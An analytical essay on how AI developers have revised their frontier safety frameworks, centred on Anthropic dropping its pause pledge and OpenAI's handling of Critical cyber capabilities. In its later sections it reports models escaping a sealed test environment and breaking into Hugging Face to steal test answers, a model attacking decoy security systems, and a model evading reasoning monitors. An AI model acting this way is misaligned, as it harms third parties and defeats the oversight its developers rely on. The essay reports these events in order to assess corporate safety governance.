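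In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at a frequency set by its Safety Advisory Group. Since 2025 it has promised to work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rightly called the new commitment weaker, but also more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the earlier one. If so, the company had already abandoned the audits in practice, and what the public lost with the new wording was mainly a standard for criticising it.

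OpenAI's 2023 framework also provided for emergency drills at least once a year, partly to find out how the organisation would respond under pressure from its own business or culture. In 2025 OpenAI gave the drills lower priority in favour of continually testing its safeguards, which won't show whether managers would agree to stop a launch.

A company can also turn a requirement into a recommendation, or into one of several ways to comply. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets a "recommended security level" for protecting a model that reaches a threshold. The company can accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also release the model openly if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. The same version kept these exceptions while raising the recommended level for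 models that could be misused, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states.

Anthropic made the largest change of this kind when it replaced its pause pledge with published goals. Companies have a reasonable case for flexible wording in their frameworks, since a rigid list of safeguards could force them to spend money on obsolete measures. But "may" allows both a sensible exception and a decision to do nothing, and outsiders usually can't tell from the wording which the company will choose.

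### Growth and market share

OpenAI linked its 2025 revision to faster releases and a growing number of competing developers. Testing models at the faster pace was a technical problem, but also a commercial one, because OpenAI could have solved it by releasing models less often.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company more reason to loosen its commitments further. According to the newsletter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release models they considered highly dangerous. This account fits OpenAI's competitor clause and Google DeepMind's use of rivals as a baseline, but not everything that growing companies have done.

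Growth does not always weaken a company's safety commitments. Meta published its new framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, the first model from an AI effort it had spent nine months rebuilding (Fortune, 2026). Meta added loss of control to the catastrophic risks it covers, and promised a preparedness report for each frontier release and a summary for the authorities of the risks from its internal use of models. It also lowered its threshold from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which a model can do even if other tools could do the same. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version more rigorous and said advanced models required safety measures that grow with the technology. A company trying to catch up may also want a fuller safety document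 to reassure customers and regulators.

xAI had less to rewrite. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and the company promised a revision within three months. It took six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime. One limit in the final version allowed a model to be deployed if it gave dishonest answers in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK, which measures whether models lie under pressure. This is more specific than anything in OpenAI's framework, and outsiders can check it, but a model could lie very often and still pass. A precise threshold isn't necessarily a demanding one.

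### Military use

Governments can put pressure on companies' commitments by offering contracts. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or injure people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission. That November, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use so that American defence agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

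The companies' argument has some merit. A blanket ban rules out defensive and administrative work along with weapons, and someone who thinks democracies need strong armed forces may feel a duty to help them. The changes also opened a large market to the companies.

Anthropic accepted military work too, but refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "any lawful use". According to the Center for AI Safety, President Trump announced on 27 February 2026 that the government would cancel Anthropic's contract. On 5 March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its products from the department and from defence contracts. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to stop anyone who did business with the military from dealing with Anthropic at all, which the department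 had no authority to do. An undersecretary justified the designation by saying that someone might subvert Anthropic's models and sabotage an operation. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Anthropic's refusal is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies always rewrite a promise when a powerful customer objects. Anthropic had a clear chance to give way and refused despite an explicit penalty. The commercial effect is less certain. The newsletter mentioned that more than a million people a day had recently been joining Anthropic's service. It did not attribute this to the dispute, but a public refusal may have attracted customers as well as losing one. Within weeks of the refusal, Anthropic also gave up its pledge to pause. A single judgement of the company's character can't easily explain both decisions, so it helps to examine the advantages and disadvantages of each promise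 separately.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and then amended it, saying the new terms prohibited domestic surveillance. Sceptics replied that the wording was vague enough to permit some of it. Contracts like this are harder for the public to assess than a usage policy because the government is the customer and often also the authority on what the law allows.

### Laws and second documents

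New laws have made companies write more about risks, including some they had neglected or dropped. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its voluntary framework, to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 and the European code of practice. The new document lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, a year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the voluntary framework. It also covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the voluntary framework's definition of severe harm.

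OpenAI has only partly restored manipulation to the risks it covers. A law can make a company name a risk without determining how seriously the company will treat it. OpenAI set three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeated its view that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

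OpenAI (2026) said that its voluntary framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks and would include practices that go beyond the law, while the new document would address specific legal duties. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for the California law. Separating the two has practical advantages, because legal definitions differ between places and change slowly, and a safety team may want to try stricter rules without asking a lawyer whether each experiment creates a liability.

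The division also affects which promises the law can enforce. OpenAI has designated the compliance document as the framework it must follow under California's Senate Bill 53. In it, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The explicit promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the voluntary document. OpenAI could therefore probably break its strictest promise without violating the bill's requirement to follow its framework, although other laws, such as those against deceiving consumers, might still apply. If the bill did cover the promise to halt, OpenAI might have deleted it. Legislators who want to enforce such a promise would do better to require it directly than to rely on a company to volunteer it.

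### What timing can show about cause

The timing of a revision can't show that an earlier pressure caused it, because AI companies launch products, raise money and negotiate with governments all the time. If a company has one major commercial event every two months, any revision will fall within about a month of one. Timing can rule out a pressure that began after the company had decided on the change, provided nobody foresaw it.

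OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and five months later its competitor Google DeepMind added its first threshold for harmful manipulation, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. Competition alone can't explain both decisions. Between the two, the European Union finished its code, which names manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. The code may have influenced Google DeepMind, but Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the change for the company, instead cited an evidence-based effort to stay ahead of emerging risks. Both explanations could be true. The law's influence on OpenAI's compliance document is much clearer, because OpenAI wrote that it had designed the document to meet legal requirements.

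A good change log would make such questions easier to answer. OpenAI's log from 2025 has twelve entries, some with reasons, but none mentions the weaker promise on audits. A fuller log would show each old sentence beside the new one, with the date of the decision, the reason for it, and any models already in training that the change affected. Outsiders could then test the reason against later events. For example, if OpenAI had dropped mandatory audits because there were too few qualified auditors, people could ask it to restore the promise once there were enough. A company might still leave out its real motive, but it would have to give a public reason that later evidence could contradict.

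OpenAI has promised something close to this for its compliance document, saying it will publish material changes, with justifications, within 30 days. It has made no equivalent promise for the Preparedness Framework, which it began rewriting in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of that framework dated to 2023, before any model had come near its Critical thresholds. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. By early December it appeared not to have published the new framework, so the April 2025 version was still the one to hold it to.

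## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause, and does its argument hold?

Anthropic based its first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's reply to a critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear. Hubinger said they were in bold on the second page.

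The 2023 policy had one narrow exception concerning rivals, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that version 2, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because it would add little risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own systems, and to press the US government to act.

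The pledge was therefore openly conditional from October 2024. But the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the phrase.

### Nine versions

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

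| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader exception for rivals; new threshold for AI research; less frequent full assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Separate thresholds for automating junior research and for dramatic acceleration; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
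| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pledge removed; Roadmap, Risk Reports and industry-wide recommendations added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it; research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded |
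| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold requires overall progress to speed up; fewer staff need see the unredacted Risk Reports |

Anthropic had loosened the policy before it dropped the pledge. When Hubinger defended the 2023 text, he cited a commitment that by the time a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have set the conditions for halting beyond that level. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to define each level's tests one level ahead, although the same version of the policy added some higher thresholds.

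In May, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 protections the same month. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from many people getting around a model's refusals, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That is plausible, but some suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to meet it.

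### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security that could stop a state from stealing a model moved to the second list, as did the duty to argue that risks were acceptable once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. Williams and Freund also noticed that radiological and nuclear weapons had disappeared from the risk categories without explanation.

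Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain protections at least as strong against chemical and biological weapons. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic mainly added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report is due every three to six months. It assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some the company uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the danger. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals create the same risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report.

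Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met.

Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Under the first, if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that every rival at that level has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them.

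Neither condition seems likely to be met soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The second promise does not apply if even one rival is careless.

### The company's case

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and has given the fullest defence of it. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, so he knows the policy better than almost anyone. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and their household has a great deal to gain from Anthropic's success.

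He began pushing for the change in February 2025, so the Pentagon dispute of early 2026 cannot have been its origin. The dispute could still have affected the timing, since, according to Mowshowitz, the board approved the new version only shortly before publication.

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky thinks that if one company paused, some of those close behind would see an opportunity, whatever promises anyone had made.

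His second reason is that evidence about risk can be inconclusive. A company reaches what he calls the grey zone when it can no longer show that a model's risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not make a good enough case that the risk of a model helping to produce weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such periods to be long, and he thinks a company that paused at the start of one would appear to be raising a false alarm.

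Security was also a problem. Staff understood the next levels of the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to comply on that timeline except by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security level, SL5, currently impossible to reach and thinks it would probably require government help.

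Finally, Karnofsky said the pledge was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, because the policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Besides the options compared earlier of keeping, breaking or rewriting a promise, a company can conclude that the promise does not apply yet, which does it very little harm unless someone checks.

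### What the old commitments achieved

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had worked as a forcing function that made the company do difficult work it would otherwise have neglected for other priorities. His best example is protection against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, separate filters that guard against jailbreaks, largely because the policy required robust protection.

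Besides building the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to run them cheaply inside products and other staff to handle customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, judge requests for exemptions and make sure that partners selling Claude ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other work to do, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic's models would have become as hard to jailbreak on these topics without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

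His account of information security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build more for security, and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large model harder to steal. But Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller, more general security work as a result. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even technical employees with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, while others had in mind a much lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic could probably have met without the new controls. The urgency disappeared at the next level, where the requirements seemed out of reach.

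Karnofsky concluded that the best targets are ambitious but achievable. Outsiders cannot compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no policy, but his account is specific and includes failures, so it deserves some weight. It supports setting better targets, but it does not show that targets work equally well without the threat of a pause, because Anthropic still had the pledge when it did the jailbreak work. Karnofsky thinks most of the force came from making a public goal of something the leadership supported, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still motivate people. He admits that these are weaker incentives than possibly having to stop training.

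Under its new system, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. The work may well be excellent, but it did not require the company to hold back a product, so it is weak evidence that such goals can replace a pledge to pause.

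### Dropping the pledge or changing its conditions

The collective action argument supports a pledge that depends on what rivals do, and Anthropic already had one. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under version 2, Anthropic started by promising strong future safeguards and could weaken them if a rival lacked equivalent ones. Under version 3, it starts by promising weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

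This matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which it expects to be common. Such uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the safeguards but is now a reason to go ahead without them. The argument that a lone pause achieves little is not enough by itself to decide which policy is better.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old text and using its exception when the time came. He objected that staff would have had two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute exception would encourage other companies to abandon promises once they became inconvenient. Both are good reasons to revise the policy early and openly. But Anthropic could have done that by stating the pledge's conditions more clearly. For instance, it could have promised to pause unless it could name a rival whose unprotected model made the pause pointless.

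A pause in the grey zone might not persuade anyone, but it can still prevent harm directly. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate before proceeding. If it must now find strong evidence of danger before it stops, it may continue throughout a long grey zone. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly and there is no single moment to raise the alarm.

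The security argument is partly sound, since a promise to do the impossible is of little use. However, RAND judged SL5 impossible, whereas the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry-wide recommendation is roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could reach that kind of protection in time either, but this was his own estimate, and it depended partly on Anthropic continuing to develop models quickly. If a safeguard is unattainable, that is a reason to replace it, but perhaps not to remove the pause from every other threshold as well.

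Karnofsky's most persuasive reason is that the pledge could distort assessments of danger. An employee gains little by admitting that his company had a motive to underestimate danger, so he is more credible here than when he argues that a pause would be useless, a view that suits his interests. But Anthropic could also have dealt with this pressure by keeping the pledge to pause and letting an independent body, which would not suffer from a pause, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replied that outside review was experimental and that few organisations had both the expertise and the independence. That was a fair objection in February 2026, but it is a reason to build up such organisations rather than to reject outside review.

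Version 3 keeps some of the pressure to underestimate risk. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high, it can still proceed by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, and it will be tempted to underestimate how much they add. But it has less to lose from being candid than before, and two more bodies must agree.

### Did people have reason to rely on the pledge?

Anthropic always reserved the right to change its policy, and Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies. He wanted them to speed up work on safeguards, test practices that the law might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

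Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, said in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said he was claiming only that the policy set clear lines, not that the lines would never move. His old comments, read literally, are consistent with this. But someone deciding whether to join Anthropic or campaign for a stricter law would naturally have taken a "commitment to pause" to mean more than that.

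Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and supports version 3, agreed that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the pledge sound much firmer than it was. He called this poor judgement and accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, suggested that the pledge weakened legislation, which is harder to establish. Thomas thought the early policies were meant to make such laws more likely.

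People who relied on the pledge have reason to complain even if Anthropic was right to drop it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it. He also thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

### A costly signal, and what rivals might learn

Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted governments to solve the collective action problem. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and justified a release anyway. Their view fits signalling theory, since a company that saw no danger would be much less willing to give up months of sales.

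Karnofsky expected that pausing in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down, as a chess player with the stronger position is to offer a draw. He did not rule out pausing alone later, and has a private document describing when he would favour it. A pause shows what a company believes, which may not convince anyone that the company is right. But a company gives up so much by pausing that the decision is some evidence of danger, and Karnofsky's grey zone barely accounts for this.

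Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Many rivals had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they had good reason to notice the change. So far there is no clear sign that they followed it. OpenAI had added its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0, and in August 2026 it stopped some of its training under a promise it had kept after Anthropic dropped its pledge.

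Another objection is that Anthropic's argument should lead it to support regulation strongly. A company that believes no company can safely stop alone should want a law that stops everyone. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its argument implies. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes was harsher, arguing that AI companies are partly responsible for political will and that Amodei had weakened it by dismissing the idea of a pause.

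Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation including compulsory audits, embedded outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also planned a policy framework on the pace of development. These steps answer part of the objection, although the first came more than six months after Anthropic gave up its own pledge.

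### Two verdicts

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but wrote in their own names. Their rather negative initial view became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used its exception, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They preferred the last option because they had never thought a pause likely and valued the reports on internal models. They still wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, and complained that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

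Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change than to break the pledge quietly later. But he concluded that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and had made it harder for companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in the future. He thinks that the new policy contains no commitments, "only statements of intent", and that readers must decide whether they trust the company's leaders. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost.

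The two sides disagree less about the decision than about how far to trust Anthropic's next promise. Williams and Freund would judge the company by whether it carries out the new policy, while Mowshowitz would discount anything it calls a commitment. His position seems too strong for the promises to publish reports, which anyone can check with little burden on the company. It seems about right for the appendix's promises to delay, which depend on Anthropic's judgement of evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see.

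### What the later Risk Reports show

If the pledge discouraged staff from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic should have become more willing to do so after dropping the pledge. The threshold for automated AI research is one way to test this. Since July 2026, a model crosses it if the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by nine, a year at double the rate multiplies it by about 81, as two normal years would.

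The July revision narrowed the second route. If AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant, Anthropic does not consider the threshold crossed. It argued that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue as it is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, admits, among other things, that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. So the report may have erred in the direction Karnofsky had worried about, even though no pause was at stake.

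Anthropic sought METR's review before its policy required one, which is to its credit. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

In early November Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), it added that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model,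 Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's general direction.

Karnofsky had expected such a declaration to be extremely damaging under the old policy. Anthropic made it days before its shares began trading, which lends some support to his claim that candour is easier when less depends on it. Another possible explanation is that companies can be sued for hiding material risks from investors. The declaration may also have appealed to investors who want to own a company whose AI speeds up its own research. It also had few automatic consequences. Outside review is compulsory only for reports on particular models that Anthropic judges to be past the threshold, and the promise to delay while in the lead also requires clear evidence that no rival is close.

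Anthropic did slow down that autumn. Lotz reported on 30 November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, not in response to any incident. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

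These decisions support Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge. They are harder to reconcile with the view that it is pointless for one company to slow down by itself, especially as Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. They also leave Anthropic to decide how long the delay lasts. In November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That commitment is broader than the 2023 pledge, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, while the old pledge at least named safeguards that outsiders could look for.

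## What have companies done when a commitment came due?

No model had yet forced Anthropic to pause when it gave up its pledge to do so. OpenAI kept a similar promise in its own framework, and less than six months later it had to decide what the promise required. It has published more about that decision than any other company has about a comparable one. But the events began with a break-in, which makes it harder to tell how much the promise achieved.

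### The break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were taking a hacking test in a sealed environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI found out a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). It had monitoring software that might have raised the alarm sooner, but OpenAI was not running it on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

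Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, in which case OpenAI should have halted their development. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but noticed a possible loophole. Under one of the two tests for Critical, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. The other test concerns novel attacks on well-defended targets and has no severity requirement.

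OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It later wrote that it had assessed Sol as High, and it deactivated the unreleased model. If the experts were right, OpenAI's promise to halt came due in July, and the company did not acknowledge that it had.

### Was Astra's development halted?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was still in force. It promised to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities when it published this promise. Taken literally, the promise would therefore stop all work on the first Critical model until OpenAI had written the missing standards.

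On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously by acting before it was certain. But it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and a significant number of these were still on hold on 18 August.

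On a strict reading, OpenAI promised to halt development and halted only part of it. A more lenient reading is that the halt had to last only until OpenAI had specified its new controls, which it had begun to do by the time of the announcement. The lenient reading fits the wording slightly better, but I doubt most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 expected a partial halt from the first day. The promise set no minimum length for the halt and named no outside judge, so OpenAI could decide when it had done enough.

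### What the break-in changed

The dates suggest that the break-in caused most of the pause. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then began the two-week pause in training, which it said was meant to harden the systems it trains models on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, telling a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He said this earlier in the same week, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

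The finding about Astra had narrower effects. OpenAI encrypted the model's stored copies and required its strictest isolation for all work involving the model. It also extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

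A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The promise probably explains part of that extra time, and might have explained more if the break-in had not already forced OpenAI to do much of the same security work. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

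### The rating and the release

To test whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser. They supervised the model but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and built a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results from an outside security firm, Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, so it deserves some credit for confirming the Critical rating on 1 September. By then, however, it had restarted its largest training run and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for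 release, so the rating was a much smaller burden than it would have been a month earlier.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Initially, only a small group of testers, including the US government, had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI planted decoys to test whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

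One result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) counted against releasing Astra. The model was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens monitoring, one of the main safeguards OpenAI was relying on, although the company noted that its evidence came largely from such tests and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. After the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and no outside body had to agree.

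Some of these safeguards still cost the company money. It monitors all customers' use of Astra with tools, at a "significant compute cost", and its monitors sometimes stop legitimate work. Restricting the hacking abilities also limits sales in a market that, according to Forlini, OpenAI considers a crucial source of revenue. Too much caution can send customers elsewhere, as when Hugging Face used a Chinese model to deal with the break-in because Anthropic's models had refused to help. But OpenAI also sells Astra's abilities to defenders, and a Critical rating may be good advertising to them.

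OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it did not manage to. This may have been for the best, because the public could judge the release by a text OpenAI had written before it knew what keeping the promise would require. Rewriting the promise first would ordinarily have been easier, but a company that has just broken into somebody else's systems would badly damage its reputation by loosening its rules.

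### The missing misalignment safeguards

OpenAI had faced a smaller test in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide or similarly large internal deployment of such a model.

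OpenAI's rule requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so it concerns the company's own use of a model more than its sale to customers. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It said it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

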